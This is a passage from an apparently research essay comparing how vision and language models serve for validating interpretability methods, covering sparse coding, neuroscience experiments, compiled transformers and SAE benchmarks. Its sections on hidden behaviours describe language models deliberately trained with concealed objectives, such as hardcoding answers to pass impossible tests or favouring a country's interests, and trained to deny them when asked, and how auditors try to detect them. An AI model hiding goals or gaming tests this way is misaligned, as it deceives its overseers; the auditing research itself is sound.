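where $\sigma$ is a scaling constant and $S$ penalises activity spread over many patterns. One of the three versions of $S$ they tried was the absolute value, which gives essentially the loss of a standard SAE. But their program searched for the best amounts for every patch, whereas an SAE's encoder computes them in one step. It also worked on pixels instead of another network's activations.

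They trained 192 patterns on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten nature photographs from the American Northwest. Nothing in the program referred to edges, yet most of the patterns became small edges at various angles and scales, much like the patterns that simple cells prefer. The learned edges were a little stubbier, on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about twice as long for simple cells. Principal components analysis, a standard technique that finds the directions of greatest variance, gave patterns spread across the whole patch.

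Olshausen and Field also ran two checks that SAE researchers returned to decades later. First, they built artificial pictures from known sparse parts, and the program recovered the parts even when they overlapped. Second, they measured the code's kurtosis, which is high when most values are near zero and a few are large. It was 20 with trained patterns and 7 with random ones, so even random patterns gave a fairly sparse code. Some of the sparsity comes from the natural pictures themselves, as some may come from the text when SAEs are trained on language models with random weights.

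The resemblance to V1 supports a theory of the cortex more than it supports SAEs. Olshausen and Field noted that several other algorithms seemed able to produce similar patterns, so an unsound method might also produce results that resemble V1. They had not explained why some simple cells prefer one direction of motion, or how later stages of the visual system work. Their next paper, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), focused on codes with more patterns than the input has effective dimensions, which is the kind of dictionary that superposition requires.

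### Synthesised images shown to animals

Feature visualisation follows gradients, which an experimenter can't calculate for a living neuron. Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, got around this by training a convolutional network to predict neurons' responses. The training data came from over 2,000 V1 neurons in each of five mice, recorded while the animals saw 5,000 photographs. An optimiser then found the image that most excited each of 150 model neurons per mouse. On later days the researchers showed these images to the same mice, along with control images of matched contrast.

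One control was the image that produced the strongest response in a purely linear model. Another was the best Gabor patch, a small set of stripes that fades at the edges and is the textbook description of what V1 neurons respond to most strongly. The researchers also searched 5,000 new photographs for the patch that most excited each model neuron.

| Control image | Neurons that preferred the synthesised image | Significantly | Significantly preferred the control |
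|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model's image | 569 of 750 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor patch | 131 of 150 | 93 | 2 |
| Best patch of a photograph | 114 of 150 | 52 | 11 |
| Whole photograph around that patch | 102 of 150 | 62 | 11 |

This is good evidence that the synthesised images reflect what the neurons respond to, although the researchers selected neurons that responded reliably and that their models predicted reasonably well. The synthesised images had the smallest advantage over photographs, and searching more than 5,000 photographs might have reduced it further. The best patches also closely resembled the synthesised images, so the two search methods produced similar results.

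Many of the images contained corners, checkerboards or curved strokes instead of simple stripes. A benchmark with Gabor patches as the correct answer would have scored these images as wrong, even though the neurons responded more strongly to them. Borowski and colleagues found that people learn more from photographs than from feature visualisations. Both results can hold, because an image can excite a neuron strongly and still be hard for a person to interpret.

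Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo did a similar experiment in 2019 on V4, an area in the middle of the monkey visual pathway. They started with a network trained to label photographs and matched its units to recorded neurons. At 40 of 59 recording sites, synthesised images produced more activity than any photograph, according to Science News' *An AI used art to control monkeys' brain cells*, and the activity was generally 39% above the maximum for photographs. The researchers also tried to excite one site while keeping others quiet, and synthesised images did this significantly better than photographs at 25 of 33 sites.

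According to MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test*, the model predicted neural responses to synthetic images in general with about 54% accuracy, compared with nearly 90% for natural images. A model can find an image that strongly excites a neuron without correctly predicting responses to most other images. DiCarlo said the models were useful whether or not anyone understood how they worked. The experiment therefore validates the model as a tool for controlling neurons, but is weaker evidence that it explains them.

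Ponce and colleagues used a monkey neuron's own responses to guide the search for images that excite it, so they didn't need a model of the neuron. In their experiment, reported in Neuroscience News' *These trippy images were designed by AI to super-stimulate monkey neurons*, a network generated images and a genetic algorithm bred new ones from those that excited the neuron most. The evolved images excited neurons more than large numbers of natural ones. The image generator still limits what such a search can find. In a more recent experiment, *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, one neuron's responses guided two parallel searches with different generators, which helps separate the neuron's preferences from the generator's influence.

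All these experiments looked for the strongest response. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* also synthesised images that activate monkey neurons as little as possible. It focused on neurons that respond in a graded way to most images, and argued that these neurons signal two features, one by raising their activity and the other by lowering it. If so, a description based only on the most activating images would miss the feature that lowers activity.

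### Features noticed first in models

InceptionV1's units for boundaries between fine and coarse detail are a more interesting test than its curve detectors because they surprised the Circuits researchers. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, a later study that shares several researchers with Walker and colleagues, found V1 neurons that may have a related function. Such a neuron's preferred image had a fixed pattern in one part and, in the other, a texture that could shift without changing the response. In photographs that excited these neurons, the border between the two parts tended to fall where fine detail met coarse.

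This is encouraging, but the mouse neurons respond to a fixed pattern on one side, which isn't part of the definition of the InceptionV1 units. Vision researchers might also expect any system that separates objects from backgrounds to develop something similar. The finding shows that studying an artificial network can suggest a feature to look for in animals, but it doesn't confirm the details of how InceptionV1 computes that feature.

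Models of real neurons can also suggest what features those neurons detect. *A chromatic feature detector in the retina signals visual context changes* used such a model to search for the coloured, moving stimuli that most excite the output cells of the mouse retina, which led to a type of cell that detects a colour contrast. Feature visualisation supplied a hypothesis that experimenters could test on the cells.

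### Models whose parts correspond to cells

The experiments so far compare the responses of whole models with those of neurons. In the retina, researchers can also compare the intermediate steps. In *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes*, Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues (2023) trained a three-layer convolutional network to predict the responses of the output cells in a salamander's retina, without giving it any data from interneurons, the cells between the light receptors and the output cells. They then compared the network's internal units with recordings of 43 interneurons from other retinas, most of them made for other studies.

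The study matched each interneuron with the most similar of the model's 16 types of internal unit. Choosing the best of 16 inflates the correlation, so the study used the best match between one recorded interneuron and another as a baseline. The model's matches were about as close. Most of the resemblance is in fairly simple patterns, such as a spot with an opposing surround, so a match is easier to find here than it would be deeper in the brain.

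They also used Integrated Gradients to calculate how much each internal unit contributed to the output. For unit $c$ with activity $a_c$, the contribution to the firing rate $r$ is

$$C_c=a_c\int_0^1\frac{\partial r}{\partial a_c}\bigg|_{\alpha s}d\alpha,$$

where the stimulus changes from a grey screen to the full stimulus $s$ as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. The contributions add up to the model's firing rate. The multiplier is now a unit's activity instead of a pixel's value, so it depends on what the model has learned.

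In one case, Maheswaranathan and colleagues used attribution analysis to study why output cells fire sooner after a stronger flash. An earlier theory explained this by a difference in timing between two pathways, one for increases in light (ON) and one for decreases (OFF). The analysis pointed instead to delayed inhibition within both pathways. This seemed to contradict drug experiments, but when the researchers re-examined the published data, the OFF pathway still showed the effect with the ON pathway blocked. Independent biological evidence therefore supported the attribution, although the researchers reinterpreted that evidence after seeing the model's result.

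If a regular series of flashes skips one, some output cells respond strongly at the moment the missing flash was due. The analysis also traced this response to three types of internal unit, and a smaller model with only those three reproduced its main features. This shows that the mechanism could produce the response, but confirming the prediction that the retina uses it would take new recordings. Hu and colleagues recommend treating mechanisms found in models as hypotheses to test, not as substitutes for evidence from the system itself.

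The salamander model also failed to reproduce one ability of real output cells, which can distinguish an object moving against its background from movement of the whole scene. The pictures it was trained on had only moved as a whole. New models trained on films of swimming fish did show the ability. Even a perfect explanation of the original model would have missed this part of the retina's mechanism.

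Researchers know much of the fruit fly's wiring. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a network from a *connectome*, a map of neurons and the connections between them. The network had 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. Neurons of the same type shared properties, so training had to set only 734 parameters. The researchers trained 50 versions to detect motion in film clips, without recordings of neural activity, and compared the results with 26 earlier studies.

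The ten best versions, taken together, correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types prefers brightening or dimming. Networks with the same wiring but random values for the trained parameters also predicted this well, so most of that success came from the wiring. These networks were poor at predicting which direction of motion a cell prefers, so that prediction required training as well as the wiring.

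Training didn't always produce the right mechanism, however. A fly neuron called T4c responds to upward motion. The model's T4c preferred upward motion in some of the 50 versions, downward motion in others, and neither in the rest. The average task error was 5.297 for the upward group, 5.316 for the downward group and 5.357 for the group with no preference. The first two differ by less than 0.4%, yet in the downward group two of the cells that send input to T4c had swapped their preferences for brightening and dimming. Networks with the same wiring and training task can therefore perform almost equally well but work in opposite ways inside. Recording from T4c alone was enough to identify the versions in which both input cells had the right preferences.

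Lappalainen and colleagues tested their approach on artificial networks that classify handwritten digits, where they knew the true activity. Using only which neurons were connected, they predicted the activity well when 10% of the possible connections existed (a median correlation of 0.85) but badly when 80% did (0.38). When they added a noisy estimate of each connection's strength, the correlation was above 0.9 in both cases. People who study a language model with published weights know the strength of every connection exactly, so they can calculate the model's activity, but they lack an independent account of what it means.

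In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) tried to provide such an account for the fly by reading its connections. He predicted that six cell types detect the orientation of local patterns. His method resembles how the Circuits researchers read the weights behind their curve detectors, except that biologists can test his predictions by recording from the cells.

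### Sparse autoencoders on recordings from mice

In *Beyond Black Boxes*, Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025) added an SAE to a transformer trained on recordings from 256 mice. The transformer predicts what a mouse was seeing or doing from its neural activity. They chose mouse visual cortex partly because biologists understand it fairly well. They concentrated on V1 and on striped patterns drifting in eight directions at five rates.

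With the SAE in place, accuracy at identifying the direction or the rate fell from about 45% to just over 40%, still well above chance. The median SAE latent responded to 40% of the 40 combinations of direction and rate, compared with 90% for the transformer's own units. Switching off latents associated with a property made the transformer worse at processing that property.

The latents are more selective than the units, but not very selective. A latent that detected a single direction at every rate would respond to only 12.5% of the combinations. The researchers also inferred what each latent responds to from the transformer's confident predictions rather than the patterns the mouse saw, so the results describe the transformer better than the mouse. An SAE that keeps only 20 of 192 latents active will tend to make them selective even without learning. Comparing it with a partly random dictionary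 would show how much of the selectivity comes from learning.

Some latents also corresponded to genetically defined types of neuron, which the transformer wasn't trained to output. This is a better test, because biologists knew the cell types independently of the model. But the latents are still part of a network that takes neural activity as input, so researchers can't look for them in the cortex the way they could look for the retina model's interneurons in the retina.

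Other researchers apply SAEs directly to neural data. *NLDisco* provides a procedure for finding latents that match behaviour or surroundings, and *Sparse autoencoders for mechanistic insights on neural computation in naturalistic experiments* (Costa, Matias and colleagues, 2025) uses SAEs on dopamine signals from a mouse. Large models, often called digital twins, predict how thousands of neurons respond to pictures or films. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) and *Manifolds and Modules* (2025) both study what happens inside such models. As the fly networks show, accurate predictions don't guarantee that a twin's layers resemble stages of the cortex.

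### Similar responses from different mechanisms

Researchers often measure how brain-like a network is by fitting a regression that predicts each neuron's response from the units in one layer. Ren and Bashivan (2024), in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?*, tested 38 networks this way on recordings from monkey V4. For ResNet-50, which they analyzed in detail, the predictions correlated above 0.6 with the responses of 85% of neurons when the pictures showed ordinary objects on natural backgrounds, but of only 38% when they showed synthetic patterns.

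Many layers of ResNet-50 predicted neurons' responses to the object pictures about equally well. For many neurons, the first layer was almost as good as the best one, although the first and last layers compute very different things. We therefore can't tell from a high score which computation a neuron performs. When Ren and Bashivan fitted the regression to synthetic patterns instead, it predicted responses to those patterns better but hardly worked on the object pictures, so each fit held mainly for its own kind of picture.

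The scores can also be too low. Suppose two networks represent the same features $z$, with activations $x=Az$ and $y=Bz$. A linear regression from $x$ to $y$ needs a matrix $M$ for which $MA=B$. If there are more features than units, usually no such matrix exists, even though the networks share every feature. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) found that replacing units with SAE latents typically raised alignment scores in toy models, with similar increases between vision networks and between networks and brains. This fits the superposition hypothesis, but a larger set of latents also gives the regression more predictors. The increase would be stronger evidence for superposition if random dictionaries didn't produce it.

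In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscience's methods to a system that people already understand, the chip from an early Atari console. They simulated the chip running three video games and treated the games as its behaviours. When they removed transistors one at a time, removing some of them stopped only one game from starting. These transistors aren't specific to a game. Each does a small general job that one game happened to need, but a researcher who didn't know the design might have called them "Donkey Kong transistors". The activity of some transistors was also closely related to the brightness of the picture, but this didn't explain what they did.

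The methods found real patterns but didn't recover the chip's organisation, such as its registers and the parts that do arithmetic. A chip differs from a brain or a trained network in many ways, so this failure doesn't prove that the same methods fail on networks. Three games are also a very small set of behaviours, and testing more would have exposed some of the mistakes. But the problem applies to any experiment that switches off a unit or latent and names it after the task that gets worse, including the one on mouse recordings. Interpretability researchers can do more with an artificial network by tracing its weights and rebuilding a mechanism by hand, as the Circuits researchers did for curves.

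### Brains that use language

Language has no close equivalent of this evidence. Only humans use language, so researchers can't study it by recording from thousands of neurons in a laboratory animal. Surgeons sometimes place electrodes in patients' brains, but most of the data come from scanners, which combine the activity of very many neurons in each measurement. There is no wiring diagram of a brain that uses language, and no list of known features like the edges that Hubel and Wiesel found.

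*Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (Tuckute et al., 2024) nevertheless reports a language version of the experiments with synthesised images. The researchers used a language model to predict which sentences would produce strong or weak responses in the brain's language areas, and the predictions held in people whose scans they had not used for training. As in the monkey experiments, controlling the brain's responses shows that the model captures something about them, but doesn't establish that the model and the brain share a mechanism.

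Work with SAEs mostly uses the model to interpret the brain. In *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026) replaced a language model's activations with SAE latents and used them, along with a measure of how unexpected each word was, to predict brain scans from eight people. They hoped to answer the criticism that such studies relate one black box to another. But the interpretation of the brain then depends on the latents' descriptions being correct, so the scans can't provide ground truth for the SAE the way a recorded interneuron can for a model of the retina.

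## What can be checked in language models

Whether vision models are better for testing interpretability methods depends on what researchers can check directly in language models. Researchers can create transformers, activations and hidden behaviours for which they know part of what a method should find, but brain scans don't provide the correct answers for language models.

### Transformers built from a known program

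Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, introduced a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. One of their programs calculates, at each position $t$ in a text, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x:

$$\text{frac}_t=\frac1t\sum_{s=1}^{t}\text{isx}_s ,$$

where $\text{isx}_s$ is 1 if token $s$ is an x and 0 otherwise. For the input "xacx", the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

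The compiled transformer has a 14-dimensional residual stream. Twelve dimensions hold the input, one holds isx and one holds the fraction. An MLP step computes isx, and the next attention step averages it over the positions so far to get the fraction. The transformer also contains an attention step and an MLP step that do nothing, so an interpretability method that attributes the calculation to either of them is wrong.

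But compiled transformers are very different from trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and each variable has its own dimensions, so there is no superposition. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a network to recover the original program from compiled weights. It reproduced more than 30% of the programs exactly, and over 70% of the programs it produced were functionally equivalent to the originals. Nobody could train such a decompiler for ordinary language models, because that would require thousands of models whose programs are already known.

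To try to make their transformers more realistic, Lindner and colleagues trained a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The model that counts x's needed only six. A compressed sorting model was almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the uncompressed model. It seems to have stored each token's target position as a single number, whereas the uncompressed model used a separate dimension for each possible position. Training had changed the mechanism, so the original program no longer described the model exactly. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating tests on compiled models as a minimum requirement.

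In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) train a transformer to follow a known mechanism. They run the program and the transformer on one input, but replace an internal value in each with the value it would have on another input. For example, if the first input is "xacx" and the second is "aaca", replacing the isx values in the program changes its final output from 1/2 to 0. They then train the transformer to make the same change when they replace the output of the corresponding MLP.

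An earlier version of this training did only that, so the rest of the network could still influence the answer. Gupta and colleagues therefore also replace the outputs of components that should play no part, and penalise any resulting change in the final output. They trained 86 small transformers this way, with weights distributed much like those of ordinary trained networks.

They used 16 of these to compare methods that search for a *circuit*, the set of components and connections that performs a task. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and measures the effect, clearly beat a method called subnetwork probing. Earlier comparisons, mostly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, had not shown a clear difference between the two. A gradient-based method did badly, but a version with Integrated Gradients was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

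Some of this ranking may be an artefact of training. Gupta and colleagues noticed that their transformers had very small gradients, possibly because they had trained them until every replacement gave the right result. Small gradients would put some methods at a disadvantage that they might not have on ordinary models. The circuits may also not be perfectly correct. When Gupta and colleagues set components to zero instead of replacing their values, some components outside the circuit affected the output, though many researchers consider this kind of test unreliable.

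Each transformer also performs only one small task, so it has too few features for a meaningful test of SAEs.

### Artificial activations with thousands of features

SAEs are easier to test on artificial activations, as Korznikov and colleagues did with 3,200 features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, made the data larger and more lifelike. They generate each activation as

$$a=b+\sum_{i=1}^{16{,}384}c_i\,d_i ,$$

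where $b$ is a constant, the $d_i$ are known directions in a 768-dimensional space, and about 34 of the $c_i$ are above zero at a time. A few features are common and most are rare. Some tend to occur together, and many belong to hierarchies, so that a feature like "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is.

They gave the SAEs 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. They matched each latent to the most similar true feature and measured how well the latent predicted when that feature was active. The best design, the Matryoshka SAE, reached an average $F_1$ of about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained on the true feature labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The two averages may cover different features, but they suggest that the information was available and the SAEs failed to isolate some of it.

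The design with the best reconstruction did poorly at finding features. It chooses latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before choosing the next. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the features overlap more by reducing the number of dimensions, this design's reconstruction improved, but its latents matched the true features less well.

The benchmark also reproduced several patterns known from SAEs on language models. For example, Matryoshka SAEs learned good latents but reconstructed poorly. This is some evidence that the data are realistic in ways that matter. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had to guess how many features a language model has and how strongly they are related, and they modeled every feature as a linear direction.

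Nothing in these activations is specific to language, so a failure here counts equally against SAEs on image models. This kind of test therefore doesn't favour either language models or vision models for validating interpretability methods.

### Hidden behaviours

Models with planted behaviours come closest to what safety researchers want to detect. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) describes a 2025 auditing game in which teams investigated a language model without knowing that its developers had trained it to pursue high scores by illegitimate means. Three of the four teams discovered this hidden objective, with SAEs among their tools. People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer.

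Other researchers then made the test repeatable by replacing the people with AI agents, and Sheshadri and colleagues extended it to many more models. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, each with one of 14 behaviours. One version favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another writes code that passes impossible tests by hardcoding the answers. For each behaviour, they trained some versions on conversations that demonstrate it and others on documents that describe it. They then used a weaker or a stronger form of training to stop each version from revealing its behaviour when asked.

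The agent can always chat with the target model, and in most trials it gets one additional tool. It makes ten guesses at the end and succeeds if any of them is right. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of trials. The best tool, which has another model write many openings for the target to continue and doesn't use the target's internals, raised this to 58.0%.

SAEs made little difference overall, but they helped the agent with one of the models that were sceptical of AI regulation. On the version that was trained on documents and had the weaker protection, the agent succeeded in 8 of 16 trials with an SAE, compared with 1 in 16 without one. Latents related to AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask the right questions. With each of three other tools, it succeeded in 14 or 15 trials.

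In another case, the agent was investigating a model that hardcodes answers. An SAE latent pointed to the input and output formats of programming competitions, which was a good clue, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the behaviour. A low score can therefore be the agent's fault. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to use the tools better.

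The results also depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that were trained on documents and had the weaker protection, but 22.2% on models that were trained on conversations and had the stronger protection. On the second group, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Sheshadri and colleagues did not make the versions show their behaviour equally often. This confounds the comparison, because a model that flatters in every answer is easier to catch than one that flatters occasionally.

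### The same habit planted in different ways

In July 2026, Szablewski and colleagues removed most of that confounder in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They planted three harmless behaviours in two small language models, OLMo2-1B and gemma-3-1b-it. The behaviours were giving false advice about baking cakes (such as setting the oven to 450°F), favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in military contexts.

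They trained each habit in seven ways. Three each used one kind of material: conversations, documents, or pairs of answers where the model learns to prefer one. Another three mixed the same material with an equal amount of unrelated data. These six all added the habit to a finished model. The seventh, integrated training, put the habit into less than 2.5% of the preference examples used in the model's original training.

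This produced 61 models, including some repeats with reordered or regenerated data. These models, along with others that were only instructed to show the habit, served as teachers for 96 distilled models. A distilled model starts without the habit and learns it from a teacher's ordinary answers.

They adjusted the amount and speed of training until models with the same habit showed it about equally often. The rates were roughly 30% for the cake advice, 12% for Italian food and 75% for submarines. They also checked that the models rarely showed the habit in unrelated contexts, and excluded a group of submarine models whose ordinary answers revealed it.

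They then tried four interpretability methods:

- An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words.
- *Steering* adds a vector to the activations and looks at how the model's answers change.
- The *logit lens* translates activations into the model's vocabulary.
- The *Jacobian lens* does the same, but corrects for changes in how successive layers represent information.

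In the main tests, each method worked on the difference between the model's activations before and after the habit was added. Real audits are harder because many real models have no suitable earlier version to compare with.

The results varied widely. Two of the submarine models based on OLMo mentioned submarines in 75% and 81% of their answers to military prompts. In the last layer, the logit lens gave words related to this habit an average of 69% of the probability for the model trained on conversations alone, but only 3% for the one with integrated training. Someone who tested the logit lens on just one of these models would have concluded either that it worked very well or that it hardly worked.

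Integrated training gave the lowest or nearly the lowest scores for activation oracles and steering on every habit. Distillation also usually made habits harder to find. With activation oracles, investigators identified the habit 41.1% of the time for the directly trained models and 16.3% for their distilled students. The rate was lowest, at 5.6%, for students of teachers trained on preference pairs.

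Adding unrelated data did not reliably hide a habit. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it made the habit substantially harder to find in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four. The rankings of the other training methods also varied across habits and between the two base models. Reordering the training data had little effect, so chance in training probably doesn't explain the large gaps. However, the researchers tested reordering only on the cake habit.

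Szablewski and colleagues left SAEs out of their main results because they found so little signal. They took the latents that were more active in each model than in its original and counted how many had descriptions related to the habit. On unrelated prompts, only one of twelve models scored above the level expected from noise, and barely (0.062 against 0.057). The test was generous because the judge reading the descriptions already knew the habit. It also involved no investigating agent, so an agent's mistakes can't explain the failure.

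On prompts about military topics, all five submarine models scored above the noise level, but an auditor would need to know the topic to choose those prompts. The failure could also come from the particular SAE, which had 16,384 latents and covered one layer, or from its automatically written descriptions. The researchers estimated the noise level from only seven control scores, so a narrow pass or failure is weak evidence.

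### What earlier successes are worth

The earlier methods did find the planted habits, but it is unclear how well they would find behaviours that nobody planted. Training a finished model on a narrow topic seems to leave traces in its activations even on unrelated text, and earlier work recovered hidden habits by amplifying those traces. A method could therefore succeed by detecting that a model had recently been trained on strange material about submarines, yet be unable to detect a preference that developed during ordinary training.

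In terms of the earlier calculation, this makes the test more lenient. Suppose an unsound method passes with probability 0.6 instead of 0.4, while a sound one still passes with probability 0.9. A pass then raises a belief of 0.5 only to

$$\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.6}=0.60,$$

instead of 0.69. A failure on the easily detected models becomes worse news, because a sound method should have had little trouble with them.

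The models with the best-hidden habits aren't necessarily the most realistic. The researchers suggest that distillation may hide a habit by removing the odd style of the training material, but nobody knows whether a distilled habit resembles one that develops naturally. There is more reason to think integrated training is realistic, though it changes only one stage of training. The models are also tiny, and a model may store a taste for Italian food differently from a plan to deceive. The study is strong evidence that developers can't generalise a score from one kind of planted-behaviour model to another, but it doesn't show which kind they should trust.

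### A test that needs no answer key

Researchers can also test a theory of what features are without planting anything in a model. If the theory predicts how SAEs should behave, they can check that prediction on an ordinary model without knowing any of its features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) did this with SAEs of different sizes.

They assume that a model represents each text $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a fixed list,

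$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{M}z_i(x)\,a_i ,$$

with at most $K$ of the $z_i$ above zero for any text. They prove that, if the texts are varied enough, this list is essentially the only efficient one. Any shorter list that still represents every text exactly must use at least twice as many directions for some of them.

A real SAE has too few latents to find every feature. Peng and colleagues prove that a well-trained SAE with $m$ latents should still find, at least approximately, every feature whose frequency $p_i$ satisfies

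$$p_i\ge C\sum_{j>m}p_{(j)} ,$$

where $p_{(j)}$ is the frequency of the $j$-th most common feature and $C$ is a constant. The sum is the total frequency of all the features that come after the $m$ most common ones. As $m$ grows, this sum shrinks and the SAE should find more features, while keeping the common ones it had already found. Many directions in a small SAE should therefore reappear in every larger one.

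This prediction was not obvious, because researchers had often seen a broad latent split into narrower ones in larger SAEs, and had found that SAEs trained from different random starting points learn different latents.

Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, which is very unlikely by chance in a space with thousands of dimensions. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of the directions for one model and 69.4% for the other had a match in all five larger SAEs.

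Two further predictions held. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis. Larger SAEs recovered both general and specific features, which the researchers checked using labelled texts about places, species and the first letters of words. In one example, a latent for words beginning with "a" was replaced by narrower ones, such as "ab", in medium-sized SAEs, but returned in larger ones. The general latent remained when the medium-sized SAEs could use more latents at once, so the splitting may come mostly from forcing the code to be too sparse.

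The theory guarantees only that some common features persist, and the guaranteed share can be very small, so a result far below 70% would also have been compatible with it. The experiments used embedding models, so the test still needs repeating on the residual stream of a model that generates text.

Directions could persist across model sizes without being the features a model uses. An untrained language model preserves the identity of each word, so an SAE might find a latent for "Stark" in untrained models of every size. Repeating the test on untrained networks would show how much of the 70% depends on training.

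SAE latents could also count as persistent when they divide a continuous feature arbitrarily. Suppose a network represents the angle of a curve as one continuous circle, and an SAE divides it among eight evenly spaced latents. A larger SAE that divides it among 24 will have a direction within 7.5 degrees of each of the eight, a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, so all eight would count as persistent. The curve detectors of InceptionV1 would be a good place to study this problem.

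### How the two kinds of evidence compare

Images and text each provide all four kinds of ground truth, but the quality differs.

| What is known | In images | In text |
|---|---|---|
| The input | Outlined objects, labelled attributes, edited pairs | Labelled topics, places and spellings; exact word swaps |
| The task | Planted shapes and watermarks | Planted words |
| The mechanism | Curve detectors in an ordinary trained network | Compiled programs and small transformers trained to follow a circuit |
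| The behaviour | Trojans that change a label | Flattery, hidden loyalties, cheating on tests |

The contents of an image are usually easier to label than those of a text, but text is easier to edit cleanly. Some text labels, such as the first letter of a word, are also beyond dispute.

Vision and language models are about even for tasks. The experiment that gave beer reviews random labels and changed their articles to "the" or "a" has the same logic as the watermarked-bird experiment.

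The most exactly known mechanisms are in transformers compiled from programs, because the program specifies every step. But a compiled task such as counting x's is much simpler than writing an essay. Curve detectors in vision models are less completely understood, but they developed in a network that learned to classify photographs. Their closest equivalents in text are circuits that people have worked out by hand in trained language models, such as the one that identifies indirect objects. Gupta and colleagues note that these circuits are not completely faithful to the models, which makes them a weaker standard for checking interpretability methods.

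The gap between vision and language models is widest for behaviour. A trojan that makes an image classifier mislabel pictures containing a fork is a hidden rule, but it has little in common with telling users what they want to hear. The language models in AuditBench are also far larger than most of the image networks used to check methods. Researchers who want to know whether a method exposes hidden loyalties have no reason to start with images, although even the best language models for this purpose have behaviours that were deliberately trained into them.

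### Whether planted image cues have the same weakness

If the way researchers plant a habit in a language model determines how easy it is to find, the same could be true of a watermark in a picture, though this is still an open question. Lindner and colleagues point out that planted image cues give a known explanation for only part of a network, so two networks could use the same watermark through different mechanisms.

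How a network is built seems to affect the scores of attribution methods, which differed between hand-written and trained networks, and between convolutional networks and vision transformers. But neither comparison isolates the effect of how researchers planted the cue. A network trained on random labels and watermarks is also an extreme case, because the watermarks are the only useful thing it can learn, whereas a hospital's network might use a scanner's mark as one clue among thousands.

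The weakness would affect the image results less, though, because many of them are failures. Five attribution methods could not consistently find a watermark in such a network, and if the watermark was unusually easy to find, their failure is even stronger evidence against them. The successes, such as Grad-CAM's on pasted objects, would need more caution.

Researchers could repeat the study of planted habits on images with fairly modest resources. They could plant the same watermark in several copies of a classifier, using a different method for each: training from scratch, briefly retraining a finished network, adding a few marked pictures to the ordinary training set, and distillation. They could then match the copies by how often removing the mark changes the label. This would measure reliance more directly than the rate at which a language model mentions submarines. Comparing the matched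 copies would show whether an attribution method's score reflects the method itself or the way the researchers planted the cue.

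## Findings from vision that were tried on language models

Researchers developed several ideas about how neural networks work internally by studying image classifiers, and later tried those ideas on language models. These cases are the most direct evidence on whether findings from vision carry over, because the results on language models are now at least partly known. They provide less evidence about ideas that failed on images, since researchers had little reason to try those on text.

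### The claims of the Circuits essay

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) opened the Circuits series with three claims that it called speculative. It claimed that networks have understandable features, which correspond to directions in a layer's activations, and that weights connect these features into *circuits* that people can read. The third claim was that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

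The evidence for readable circuits also covered features more complex than curves. One unit in InceptionV1 detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. Other units detect dogs' heads through two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other and then feed into units that respond to heads facing either way.

In a convolutional network, the weight between two units is the same for every picture, so a researcher can look it up. In a transformer, the connections between positions change from prompt to prompt, because the text influences which earlier words each position draws on. Researchers have still traced circuits in language models, but usually for one narrow task at a time. The vision work correctly suggested that language models would contain such circuits, but it was a poor guide to how hard they would be to find.

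Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network, but they described their evidence that features recur across models as anecdotal. All four are convolutional networks that process photographs, so this was weak evidence about transformers that process text.

### From polysemantic units to sparse autoencoders

One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualisation produced whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts rather than something cats and cars share. Units like this make circuits hard to interpret, because if a unit with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections.

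Olah and colleagues also found a clean car detector in one layer. The next layer spread the detector's output over several units that mainly detect dogs, which they called superposition. Later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart because the two rarely appear in the same place.

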